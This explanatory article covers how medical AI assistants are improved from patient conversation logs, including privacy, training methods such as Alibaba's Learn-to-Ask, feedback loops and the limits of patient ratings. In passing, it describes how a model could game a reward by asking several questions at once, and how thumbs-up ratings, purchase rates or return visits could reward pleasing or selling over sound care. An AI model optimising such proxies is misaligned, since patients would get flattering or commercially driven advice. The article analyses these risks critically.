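# Improving medical AI assistants from patient conversations: privacy, feedback loops and clinical drift

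## What do medical AI assistants record, and what does learning from it mean?

A medical AI assistant is a program that answers health questions in ordinary language. Most current ones run on a large language model, a system trained on a very large amount of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. Some are general chatbots that people ask about their health, and others belong to a pharmacy, a telehealth company or a hospital. Whoever runs the assistant usually keeps a record of the conversations and can use it to change how the model answers later patients. This can improve the advice, but it can also expose private information or teach the model things that are medically wrong.

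### What one conversation leaves behind

Suppose a 58-year-old woman started lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, six weeks ago and now has a dry cough that keeps her awake. One night she asks an assistant whether she should stop taking the pills. She has reason to suspect the drug, because lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor, and these drugs give some people a persistent dry cough. A good answer would be roughly that she shouldn't simply stop, since her blood pressure may rise again, but should ask her prescriber about switching to another kind of drug, and should get emergency help if her lips or face swell or she has trouble breathing.

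The stored record of that exchange, with everything the operator has attached to it, is an interaction log. A full one might look like this:

| Part of the log | In the example |
| --- | --- |
| Text | Her question, the assistant's answer, the date and hour |
| Uploads | A photo of her home blood-pressure readings, a PDF of last month's kidney test |
| Model version | The model, instructions and reference sources running that night |
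| Rating | A thumbs-up on the answer |
| Follow-up messages | A note ten days later that she stopped the pills and the cough has eased |
| Later events | A bottle of cough syrup, an appointment, a new prescription, perhaps a diagnosis |

Few operators hold all of this data. Data about later events varies most between operators, because a company can link a conversation to a purchase or diagnosis only if it also has a record of that event.

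### Who runs the assistant

A general chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot logs what the user types and uploads, and the range of data in these logs has been growing. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) introduced a feature that lets US users connect Apple Health data and hospital records, so medications, lab results and recent visits can enter a conversation. During early testing, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside the app's dedicated health area. Health conversations are therefore mixed with those on other topics, and an operator has to find them before it can study them or keep them out of training.

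A pharmacy or telehealth company often knows what the patient did next. In China, JD Health has built its assistant into the sale of medicines and medical devices, and goods bring in 83% of its revenue, according to 虎嗅网's *健康AI入口之战加剧* (2026), a Chinese business report. A cough syrup purchase there could be recorded alongside the chat. Amazon's primary-care company, One Medical, has an assistant that answers questions, books appointments and manages medications, according to eMarketer's *Microsoft launches AI-powered Copilot Health for patient data and insights*. Afu, a health app from the Chinese company Ant Group, goes further. 凤凰网's *阿福用户已达1.5亿！蚂蚁CEO韩歆毅：AI更大价值是让人少生病、少生大病* (2026) reported in November that the app combines wearable readings, test reports and electronic records into a running personal file and links users to doctors, and that its newest version takes video calls.

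Inside a hospital or clinic, the assistant can run alongside the medical chart. MedCity News (2026) gives the example of Emmie, a digital patient companion from Epic, whose record-keeping software many American hospitals use. OpenAI sells a version of its chatbot to healthcare organisations, and its *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* announced agents and plugins in November 2026 that work across those organisations' software. Logs in this setting come closest to recording what happened to her, because they could include the doctor's note that lisinopril caused the cough, the switch to a different drug, and the blood-pressure reading three weeks later.

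The walls between these settings are thin, however. One Medical's records, for instance, are among those that a patient can now connect to ChatGPT.

### How many people use them

In January 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reported that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. By July, OpenAI put the weekly number at more than 300 million. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reported that over 40 million people a day were asking in January, and that health care made up more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages worldwide. At Microsoft, Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah counted over 50 million health questions a day in *Health Check*, including those asked on the search engine Bing. In December 2026, 钛媒体's *阿福App国际版已在非洲地区上线* reported that Afu has had 150 million users in China and answers about 20 million health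 questions a day.

These figures can't be added together because some count people per week, some count questions per day, and Afu's 150 million is a cumulative total that may include people who tried the app once. "Health" is also a wide category. About 9% of the Copilot questions concerned fitness and lifestyle coaching, and 5.8% concerned insurance, benefits or finding care.

The health-policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 29% of US adults turn to AI chatbots for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024 (Becker's Physician Leadership, *29% of US adults use AI for health information monthly*). Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* and found that 34% ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what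 is causing symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. Among those who use chatbots for health, 29% would be extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with one, while 26% would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable.

Kikuchi and colleagues found that 44% of adults under 30 use chatbots for health, against 17% of those 65 and over. People on blood-pressure drugs are mostly older, so American logs probably hold too few of them. Afu seems to reach more older people, who make up a quarter of its users. The person typing is also often not the patient. US users sent more than 40 million ChatGPT messages a week about someone else's healthcare in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026). If the woman's daughter had asked about the cough, the mother's prescription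 would be in a log under the daughter's account.

### Counting, checking, testing, training

An operator can count and summarise its logs, search them for errors, build tests from them, or train a model on them. Only training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output for a given input.

The mildest use of recorded conversations is to count what people ask about. Tolmachev and colleagues used software to extract the topic and intent of more than half a million health conversations that people had with Copilot in January 2026. No human read the conversations. In nearly one in five, people described their own symptoms, wanted help with their own test results or were managing their own conditions. Questions about emotions and wellbeing rose from 3.4% of the total in the daytime to 5.2% at night. Figures like these are aggregated data, which means they are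 totals and shares over many people and contain no individual's record.

The underlying conversations were de-identified, which means someone removed identifying details to a legal or technical standard, though some risk of identification may remain. Anonymity is a stricter standard, which data meets only if nobody could reasonably link it to a person by any means they are likely to use. The woman's log without her name still has her age, her drug, her kidney test and the night she wrote, so it is far from clear that removing her name makes it anonymous.

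To find errors, an operator has to go back to the assistant's answers. They could pull every conversation about ACE inhibitors and cough, then count how many answers told the patient to stop the drug without speaking to anyone. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experimental study of patients using a chatbot, shows the kind of work involved. It drew on 1,192 turns (a turn being one patient message and the reply) from 956 visits. A small language model sorted each message into one of eight intents. The next step identified which of four clinical topics came up, and the last classified the chatbot's stance on each topic, meaning whether it recommended the treatment or test and whether it raised any caution against it. For lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor, the same scheme would identify answers that favoured staying on the drug, answers that warned against it, and answers that did both. A clinician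 would still have to decide which answers were right.

Some messages, such as "so should I stop?", are hard to classify because their meaning depends on the earlier conversation. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which used real conversations from four countries between December 2022 and February 2026, therefore gave its classifier the previous five turns along with each new one. Both studies used a language model to do the sorting, so their counts include any mistakes it made.

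A test is a fixed set of questions with a way of marking the answers. An operator could take the cough question from the log, remove the identifying details, and have physicians write down what a good answer must contain. Physicians wrote marking schemes of this kind for OpenAI's HealthBench, with criteria such as safety, clarity and whether the answer sends the patient to a doctor when it should. OpenAI reported that by January 2026 more than 260 physicians had given feedback on its models' outputs over 600,000 times. Running a test doesn't change the model, but the operator may use the score to choose which model patients get next.

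Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a few thousand conversations about drug side effects in which pharmacists have corrected the answers. Preference tuning is fine-tuning that makes approved answers more likely and disapproved answers less likely. The approval might come from physicians or from patients pressing a thumbs-up. Many preference tuning methods use a reward, which is a score that training is designed to raise. If thumbs-ups supply the reward, training will favour whatever earns them. The woman's thumbs-up is a proxy measure, something easy to record that stands in for what matters, which in her case is controlled blood pressure and a night's sleep. ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, although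 the terms differ between products.

An operator can also act on what it finds without training the model. It might rewrite the instructions the model receives with every question, or give the assistant a better drug reference. Both are model updates, meaning changes to a deployed assistant that can alter its answers, whether to its weights, instructions, sources or safety filters.

### Memory, and why models change in versions

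Suppose the woman comes back a month later and the assistant's first reply mentions lisinopril. The operator's software saved a note and gave it to the model along with her new question. The model's weights did not change because of her conversation. They are the same ones that serve other users of that version, and if she deletes the note, the model no longer receives it. OpenAI separates this kind of memory from training. ChatGPT can form memories from a user's health conversations and can draw on connected medical records when it answers, but the company does not train its foundation models (the general models underneath its products) on those records or on conversations that use them.

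Most deployed models also stay fixed between releases. The developer trains a new version, tests it and replaces the old one with it. OpenAI has released its health improvements this way, as part of named models. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*, reported in June that GPT-5.5 Instant, the default for free users, performed comparably to OpenAI's frontier models on the company's own health evaluations. By July, paying users had GPT-5.6 Sol, which was stronger still. Two people who asked the cough question on the same evening that month could have received answers from different models.

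If the woman tells the assistant that it has misread her kidney test, the correction helps only her, at least until someone trains on it. An error in the current version can recur for everyone who asks a similar question until the operator changes something. A new version's behavior, good or bad, can reach a huge number of people within days.

Developers can test a fixed version of a model against its predecessor before patients depend on it, and go back if the new one turns out worse. A model that changed after every chat would leave no time for this test. The log should also record the version, because otherwise nobody can tell which model gave a piece of bad advice or whether that model is still running. Even with fixed weights, the advice can change, because instructions and sources can change between releases. Clinical drift (a change over time in how well the advice fits current good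 care) can also happen when nobody changes the model.

### The case for learning from logs

An exam question about this cough would include the drug class, the relevant history and a short list of answers, one of them correct. The woman may not know that lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor or think to mention that she also has a cold. A model can do very well on the exam and still fail to ask her for the information she leaves out.

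Developers now test medical assistants on more than examination questions, but the newer test sets contain very different mixes of questions. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) sorted the questions in six test sets by type. In HealthSearchQA, a collection of common search-engine queries, 83.4% of the questions asked for general information on a health topic and 12.0% were about the user's symptoms. The shares were 3.0% and 52.3% in MedRedQA, which comes from a Reddit forum, and 7.7% and 37.5% in HealthBench. By comparison, about 40% of the Copilot questions were about understanding symptoms, conditions and treatments, and 10.9% were about interpreting symptoms or test results. The categories do not match exactly and Copilot is only one product, but none of these test sets closely resembles its traffic. Developers have to look at their own logs to learn what people ask their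 assistants.

Logs can also obscure the connection between conversations about the same illness. In *Directional AI Advice*, 81.5% of conversations consisted of a single turn, so the typical exchange looks like a quick question and answer. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 25 patients keep diaries for four weeks and found that their use of language models extended well beyond a single exchange. Patients used them to make sense of symptoms, prepare for appointments, understand what the doctor had said and find comfort in between. These findings are compatible, since one illness may produce a dozen short conversations. An operator that studies each conversation separately will miss the course of the illness. In the example, it would have the thumbs-up but not the message ten days later in which she mentions that she has stopped her pills.

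Medical guidance also changes. In 2017 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered their threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. A model trained on older text would keep using the old number unless its operator updated the weights or gave it a newer source. The operator can spot such a gap quickly in the logs, because patients will write that their doctor told them something different. But some of those patients will have misheard, so the operator still has to read the guideline to find the right number.

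## How are patient conversations turned into a changed model?

Before an operator can train on its logs, it has to turn them into examples of good answers, or into scores that separate better answers from worse ones. It usually collects the conversations, filters out the useless ones, removes identifying details, and then selects the cases worth learning from before labeling or scoring them. The operator then trains a new version, tests it, releases it and starts collecting again. Few health services have published how they do this. The fullest account comes from the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which trained a pharmacy assistant on conversations between pharmacists and patients.

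### From a log to a training set

HelpMum, a Nigerian health organisation, runs two chatbots on WhatsApp, one for pregnancy and child health and one for vaccination. *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues, 2026) describes how HelpMum's staff used the chatbots' logs, along with other material, to fine-tune two small models. The staff removed duplicates, standardised the text and split it into question-and-answer pairs.

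This format suits most training software, but it splits up the record of an illness. The lisinopril patient's first question would make one pair, and her later note about stopping the pills would go into another or be lost.

HelpMum's staff removed identifiers by deleting the columns that held user IDs, phone numbers, names and locations, and kept the cleaned questions and answers. Ajibade and colleagues conclude that nobody could then re-identify a user, although deleting a column doesn't remove names typed into messages. HelpMum's terms of service allow it to use anonymised conversations for research and to improve the service.

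A random sample of patient conversations consists mostly of routine questions, which the current model may already answer well. An operator can learn more from conversations that the model handled badly, or from those where a mistake would be dangerous, such as one in which a patient on lisinopril mentions a swollen lip. But if the training set contains too many emergencies, the new version may start telling people with an ordinary dry cough to go to hospital.

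Someone then has to decide what a good answer would have been. The answers in HelpMum's logs came from its own chatbots, so any mistake left after cleaning became an example for the new model to copy. A clinician could correct every answer first, but that takes a lot of expert time, so developers look for labels already in the logs.

### What training takes from a conversation

The simplest method is imitation, which means fine-tuning the model to reproduce a person's reply. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) used messages that primary-care patients sent through the online portal of a large American academic hospital. From 610,000 messages, the researchers assembled 146,000 pairs, each containing a patient's message and a clinician's written response. They used 144,000 of these pairs for training, each with a summary of the patient's chart.

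Imitation copies the wording of one reply from each pair, whether that reply was excellent or hurried, and gives no credit for a different reply that would have been just as good. It also copies the clinicians' manner. Their replies averaged 53 and 55 words in two of the hospital test sets, so a model that imitates them will tend to be brief as well.

Preference tuning needs two replies to the same message and a judgment about which is better. Conversation logs seldom contain a second reply, because the patient saw only one. If a clinician wrote that reply, the developer can have the model write another and treat the clinician's as better. The developer can also pair a draft that a clinician rejected with the version they sent. A patient's thumbs-up can also supply the judgment, if patients can recognise good advice. The model usually learns only which reply is better, not by how much.

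Reinforcement learning depends less on the wording in the log. The developer gives the model a logged conversation up to some point, has it write several new replies, and scores each with a reward. Training then makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. If the reward is good, the model can learn to write better replies than those in the log.

The log shows how the patient answered the pharmacist's question, but not how she would have answered a different one. Some developers simulate the patient instead. In *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (2025), a chatbot explained hospital discharge notes to a second language model that played the patient. The simulated patient then took a quiz on the note, and its answers determined the chatbot's reward. Rewarding understanding is sensible, but a language model may easily follow an explanation that would confuse a tired 80-year-old.

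### Learn-to-Ask

*Grounded in Reality* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Learn-to-Ask, a method Alibaba's researchers developed to train an assistant to ask about a patient's symptoms before it recommends an over-the-counter medicine. The method avoids simulation by scoring one reply at a time against what a real pharmacist went on to do. The published experiments used 2,000 anonymised conversations between licensed pharmacists and people seeking such a medicine, with 1,600 for training and 400 for testing.

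One of their examples starts with a patient who has a cold and a bad cough. The next questions establish that there is no fever, that the cough brings up phlegm, and that the phlegm is yellow. Learn-to-Ask cuts a conversation like this at every turn:

1. At the first cut, the model in training sees only the patient's opening complaint and the brief reply to it.
2. A larger language model reads the rest of the conversation and lists the useful new information that the pharmacist went on to collect. Here the list is fever, type of cough and colour of phlegm.
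3. The model in training has to ask for something on that list.
4. At later cuts the list gets shorter. When nothing remains on it, the right decision is to stop asking and move on to the recommendation.

One conversation therefore yields several training examples, without anyone having to label each one by hand. The list also allows for different styles, since two good pharmacists might ask about fever and phlegm in opposite orders. With imitation, only the question that came next in the log would count as correct, whereas Learn-to-Ask gives full credit for either.

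The reward for each reply is

R = Rs × (1 + β × Ra) + Ω

Rs is 1 if the model makes the same decision as the pharmacist about whether to go on asking, and 0 if it doesn't. Ra scores the question itself. It is 1 if the question asks directly for something on the list, 0.5 if it is relevant but less precise, and 0 if it is irrelevant. The number β sets how much the quality of the question counts, and Ω is an extra term for the form of the reply. With β = 1 and Ω = 0, the scores at the first cut would be:

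| The model's reply | Rs | Ra | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A precise question ("Do you have a fever?") | 1 | 1 | 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 |
| A merely relevant question ("How bad is the cold?") | 1 | 0.5 | 1 × (1 + 0.5) = 1.5 |
| An irrelevant question | 1 | 0 | 1 × (1 + 0) = 1 |
| A decision to stop, which is wrong here | 0 | 0 | 0 × (1 + 0) = 0 |

Rs multiplies everything in the bracket, so even a good question gets no reward if it is asked at the wrong time. Once the pharmacist has heard enough, asking another question scores 0 and stopping scores 1.

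In the experiments, when the model correctly continued, Ω added 1 point for a reply with exactly one question and half a point for a reply with two. Without this bonus, the model could have raised its score by asking five questions at once, since one of them would probably be on the list. β must have been above 1, because the smaller model's average reward reached 3.27 and β = 1 allows a maximum of 3.

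Wei and colleagues also aimed to stop a model from earning reward by asking the same generic questions in every conversation. They wanted to keep such questions off the lists, and one option they describe is to flag any item that appears in more than, say, 80% of a sample of conversations. This has a medical drawback, because health professionals do ask almost everyone about allergies, pregnancy, past illness and the medicines they already take.

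This makes the reward more informative about the particular case, but it removes credit for some of the most important safety questions, such as which medicines the patient takes. A pharmacist has to ask that to recognise a cough caused by lisinopril. Taken literally, the published formula would also make "stop" the right decision when only an allergy question remained, because the list would be empty. An appendix mentions turns with an empty list and the label "continue", so the researchers may have handled this more carefully than the formula suggests. An operator using the method would still do well to run a fixed safety checklist before any recommendation.

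### What the trained model did better

The researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5, a model family Alibaba released in 2024, one with 7 billion weights (7B) and one with 32 billion (32B). Each model wrote five replies to each cut conversation. The training algorithm compared each reply's reward with the average for the five and made the above-average replies more likely.

These are the results for the 7B model on the test conversations, as shares of the relevant turns:

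| Version | Well-targeted questions | Correct decisions to stop | Correct decisions to continue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions only | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| Imitation | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Preference tuning | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.94 |
| Learn-to-Ask | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Before training, the model almost always kept asking questions, whether or not it had enough information. Training it by imitation got it to stop asking but made its questions worse. Learn-to-Ask improved both. On the 32B model, well-targeted questions rose from 0.13 to 0.37 and correct stopping from 0.52 to 0.88.

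Both parts of the reward mattered. Without the score for stopping, the 7B model made the right decision to stop only 2% of the time. Without the score for the question, its result on well-targeted questions fell to 0.19. Multiplying the two parts instead of adding them made little difference, since a version that added them scored 0.38 on questions and 0.95 on stopping.

The comparison with preference tuning is less convincing because the researchers paired each pharmacist's reply with a rejected reply that had nothing to do with the conversation. A model can learn to tell these apart without learning which of two sensible questions is better. A fairer test would have used rejected replies that were plausible but slightly worse.

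The scores also measure agreement with pharmacists, since a question counts as well targeted if it asks for something the pharmacist later found out. When the trained 7B model rightly continued, 59% of its questions missed that standard, though some of them may have been medically sound. Because the test used the same kind of score as the training, it can't show whether the pharmacists themselves asked the right things.

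### The live service and the rise in purchases

Alibaba then used the method for its Medication AI Assistant, which has thousands of users a day. The training data for this version was more than 100 times larger and covered ten times as many medical conditions. The 32B model clearly beat the 7B model on this data, so Alibaba deployed the larger one.

For four weeks, part of the traffic went to the new model while a control group used the previous one. Wei and colleagues report that the new model collected complete information in 93% of cases and that 88% of its questions were good. They do not give the control group's figures, so readers can't tell how much the new model improved on the previous one, if at all.

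The paper also reports that conversations led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as in historical data from a parallel service staffed by humans. This comparison doesn't use the control group. The customers, prices, season or app layout may have differed between the two services. If the historical data included more of the summer, for example, the new service would have sold more cold medicine even with an identical assistant. The paper describes the model as superior to human experts in one place and comparable to them in another, and the purchase rate is its only figure comparing them.

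Even a fair comparison of purchases would not measure health. If the woman on lisinopril had asked this assistant about her cough and bought syrup, the conversation would have counted as a success, but she would probably have bought nothing if the assistant had worked out that her blood-pressure drug was the likely cause and sent her to her prescriber. The purchase rate measures something the pharmacy cares about, and a confused customer may well leave without buying. But the rate can also rise when the assistant recommends medicines to people who don't need them.

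After launch, the company keeps retraining the assistant. Staff periodically pick out live conversations that were ambiguous or that the assistant handled poorly. Human experts review them and add them to what the researchers call anchor sets, small collections of cases with expert-approved answers. These sets are a reference for the language models that extract the lists and score the questions. A program tries different wordings of the instructions for those models and keeps the ones whose output agrees best with the experts. The company then trains the assistant again with the adjusted reward. An expert can therefore influence thousands of scores by correcting a handful of cases. If a new safety guideline comes in, the experts can add cases that reflect it.

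The expert review also addresses a problem that appears only after deployment. A pharmacist asked the questions in the original logs, but the model asks them in the new ones. If the company extracted its targets from the new logs in the same way, it would train the model to reproduce its own behavior, creating a feedback loop in which the model's outputs shape its later training data. The anchor cases add outside judgment, but only for the cases someone selects for review. The paper does not measure how much this review process improved the live assistant. In the offline experiments, the researchers tested automatic tuning only on the assistant's own instructions. The total reward rose very slightly on the 32B model and fell slightly on the 7B model.

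Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the model picks up the habits of the experts it learned from, including a preference for short conversations. The pharmacists typically finished in three to five turns, which is efficient for a simple cold but may be too few for a patient with several illnesses. The researchers suggest penalising any conversation that ends without a critical safety question, such as one about allergies, even if the expert left it out too. They also found that the 7B model became slightly worse at detecting false medical statements after training, and they advise monitoring this in real use.

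### What other health services have disclosed

HelpMum is unusual in reporting both a success and a failure. Two Nigerian doctors on its staff compared each fine-tuned model with the general model it was built on, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They used 100 questions on pregnancy and 100 on vaccination, and flagged medical errors, safety concerns and advice that didn't suit local conditions. After fine-tuning, the number of flagged problems fell from 14 to 7 on pregnancy but rose from 13 to 38 on vaccination, where safety concerns alone went from 3 to 15. Most of those safety concerns involved the cold chain, the system for keeping vaccines at a safe temperature on the way to the patient.

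Ajibade and colleagues suspect that the training data caused the extra errors. Clinicians had prepared about 32% of the 36,000 question-answer pairs on pregnancy. The vaccination set had only about 9,000 pairs, none from clinicians, and a language model had written about 89% of them from web pages. The two sets also differed in size and subject, so the study can't show which difference mattered. It also can't show what the patient logs contributed, because the team didn't train a version without them. The doctors' overall preference scores for the two vaccination models were nearly identical, at 4.16 and 4.14 out of 5, so an operator that looked only at those scores would have missed the extra errors.

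Hippocratic AI, an American company, sells agents that talk to patients by phone about matters such as medicines, test results and appointments. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company learns from these calls. More than 7,000 licensed clinicians have played the patient in over 500,000 test calls, and their labels help to train verifiers, models that check the main model's work. For real calls, reviewers look for failures in transcripts, incident reports and records of when the agent passed a patient to a human, and the company uses what they find to update the verifiers and the rules for handing over a call. Most of the detailed labels described in the paper come from the test calls.

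Hippocratic AI's system, Polaris, gave correct advice 99.38% of the time in its third version and 99.90% in its fourth, according to Mukherjee and colleagues. But the fourth version also had new speech recognition and other changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gain came from the conversation logs. The company's *Polaris 3* credits lessons from over 1.85 million patient calls, and its *Built For Trust* describes Polaris 5.0 as built on more than 200 million patient interactions. "Built on" could mean that the company trained the main model on those interactions or that it searched them for errors and fixed what it found, a difference that matters to patients who want to know how their calls were used.

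Slingshot, the company behind the therapy chatbot Ash, described three stages of training in July 2025. It first trained the model on a large body of behavioural-health data, and its clinical team then fine-tuned it. In the last stage, reinforcement learning adapts the chatbot using immediate and longer-term "signals from the conversation". That phrase could cover a user's mood improving or a user simply coming back more often, and a model rewarded for return visits may behave very differently from one rewarded for recovery.

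Jacaranda Health's PROMPTS service in Kenya exchanges text messages with pregnant women and new mothers. According to *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, its software classifies each message by topic and urgency, then answers about 86% of cases automatically. Trained clinical agents answer the rest. Their replies are probably among the most useful training examples a developer could have, because they are expert answers to messages the software passed on. Jacaranda's language model UlizaMama answers more than 12,000 maternal-health questions a day. *Demo*, a short paper on how its developers built it, describes an automated auditor that checks the quality of live answers. Such a tool could also find cases for the next round of training.

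Companies have commercial reasons to keep their methods private, and health messages are too sensitive to share freely. Some developers still publish their material. In *Enhancing Maternal Healthcare*, Zhao and Samey fine-tuned a small model to tell urgent maternal-health messages from non-urgent ones and released both the model and the dataset.

### Changing the instructions or sources instead

An operator can collect and review patient conversations without changing the model's weights. *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for India that answers high-risk questions with templates written by experts. For other questions, it retrieves passages from selected guidelines and has a language model answer from them. The team evaluated the system on 781 real queries. If a query exposes a wrong answer in a system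 like this, the developer can correct the template or replace the guideline passage.

This kind of fix takes hours instead of weeks, and anyone can later see what changed and reverse it. It also keeps the patients' words out of the model's weights. Training is less predictable because new examples may not fully displace an old blood-pressure threshold that the model learned from thousands of documents, and they may change its answers on other topics. Better sources seem like the right fix for HelpMum's trouble with vaccine storage, since an assistant can look up storage temperatures and time limits.

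The operator still needs experts to notice the errors. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2024) studied a WhatsApp chatbot for community health workers in India, with human experts in the loop. The workers asked it basic and sensitive questions that they hesitated to ask their supervisors, and they treated it as an authority. People who trust an assistant that much will seldom report its mistakes, so the log may contain little evidence of them.

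Better sources also don't help when the assistant fails to ask a question it should. An instruction to ask might help, if the model follows it. In Alibaba's experiments, the untrained models had instructions to ask one question at a time and to stop when they had enough information. The 7B model stopped correctly in 16% of cases and the 32B model in 52%, which is still not good enough for a pharmacy.

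Google researchers combined instructions with training, without using deployment logs. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) began with a prototype instructed to ask between four and ten clarifying questions before answering. They interviewed 33 people over three rounds of testing and revised the assistant in response, with new instructions and reinforcement learning. In a blinded comparison, 130 people rated the revised assistant as more helpful and better tailored to their concerns than Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model it was based on. The interviews were enough to improve how the assistant asked questions, but the ratings don't show that its medical answers were more accurate.

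Newer models probably follow instructions better than the 2024 models that Alibaba trained, so some of what Learn-to-Ask achieved may no longer require training. An operator can check this with a small test. It could add an instruction telling the assistant to ask anyone with a cough which medicines they take, then try it on a few hundred logged conversations about coughs. If the model still fails to ask, the operator has a good reason to train it and already has many of the cases it would need.

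## Can patients' reactions show whether the advice was right?

Patients may react to an answer by pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down, rephrasing the question, complaining, or closing the app. Operators would like to learn from these reactions because they are plentiful and easy to collect. How much operators can learn depends on what the patient could know.

A patient knows her own history and whether she understood the answer. Suppose a woman asks about a cough caused by her lisinopril. If she replies "what's an ACE inhibitor?", the wording was unclear. If she replies that she has already said which pills she takes, the assistant missed part of the conversation. Nobody is better placed to notice these faults. But if the assistant blames a lingering cold and suggests syrup, she can't recognise the missed diagnosis, because she didn't know what was causing the cough. She also couldn't tell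 that a suggested dose was too high for her kidneys. She may give a wrong answer a thumbs-up because she found it clear and kind.

An abandoned chat is even harder to interpret. The patient may have got what she needed, given up, fallen asleep or left for the emergency department, and the log would look the same in each case.

A single rating also combines qualities that patients can judge separately. In *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery*, a survey at one clinic, patients gave chatbots' health answers a median of 5 for comprehensibility and 4 for medical accuracy. A thumbs-up can't record that difference, and it doesn't let patients answer "I can't tell". *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) gave primary-care patients such an option, and more than 20% chose it when asked whether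 the treatment plan was appropriate, though partly because the question didn't fit the AI's role in that clinic.

### Can lay people recognise a wrong answer?

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-3, a model far weaker than today's. NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a site where physicians answer the public, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians then judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. They rated 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low. An answer was rated low if most verdicts were "maybe" or "no", so the low group included doubtful answers as well as plainly wrong ones.

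The team recruited 300 people, 100 for each of three experiments. Each person saw ten questions with one answer apiece, drawn from 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy ones. In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written the answer, and they were right about half the time, which is no better than chance. In the second, 96 people who passed the screening rated the answers without knowing the source:

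| Rating | Doctors | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The low-accuracy answers scored slightly above the doctors' on all three measures, though the differences were not statistically significant. In the third experiment, telling people that a doctor had written the answers raised their trust in the high-accuracy AI answers but not in the low-accuracy ones.

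One of the published questions asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. GPT-3 answered that it might. The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drain between the ribs. A reader who didn't already know that would see nothing wrong with GPT-3's answer.

The participants were only imagining themselves as the patient, and most were between 18 and 49. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), a newer study, had a more encouraging result. It showed 115 people 15 short chatbot exchanges about common problems such as heartburn and a child's fever. On average, about 75% of participants agreed that the accurate advice was accurate, and only 23% agreed that the inaccurate advice was. The figure for inaccurate advice ranged from 11% for heartburn to 36% for a headache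 with visual disturbance. But only five exchanges were inaccurate, an AI had written them that way on request, and the researchers classified them without a clinician. Deliberate errors about common problems may be easier to spot than a good model's accidental ones.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated answers from GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 questions from a Reddit forum. The physicians found clear differences between the models in accuracy and potential harm, while the lay raters scored all three about equally well. Lay people tended to find GPT-5's answers harder to understand when physicians thought those answers were more accurate and complete.

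Patients with experience of an illness may be better judges of advice about it. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a patient panel compared chatbot and physician replies to messages from people with cancer. When the message concerned a medical decision, the panel rated the chatbot's reply untrustworthy or only slightly trustworthy in 49% of ratings, against 7% for physicians' replies. When it concerned general patient education, the panel trusted chatbot and physician replies about equally. So patients can notice weak advice, at least on decisions they may have faced themselves, although a low trust rating doesn't prove the advice was wrong.

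### Who gives ratings, and about what

An operator also hears from only some of its users. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. More than three quarters were aged 18 to 34, and 63% were men. Of those surveyed, 76% had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and daily users were more likely than others to do so. Only 29% had ever written a comment, the kind of feedback most likely to explain what was wrong. Those who commented mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, describe their own use of the tool or report a technical fault. Social and ethical concerns were the least common motive.

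The survey reached early adopters and, by its own account, does not represent any wider group. Still, if the people who rate health answers resemble its respondents, they poorly represent patients who take blood-pressure drugs.

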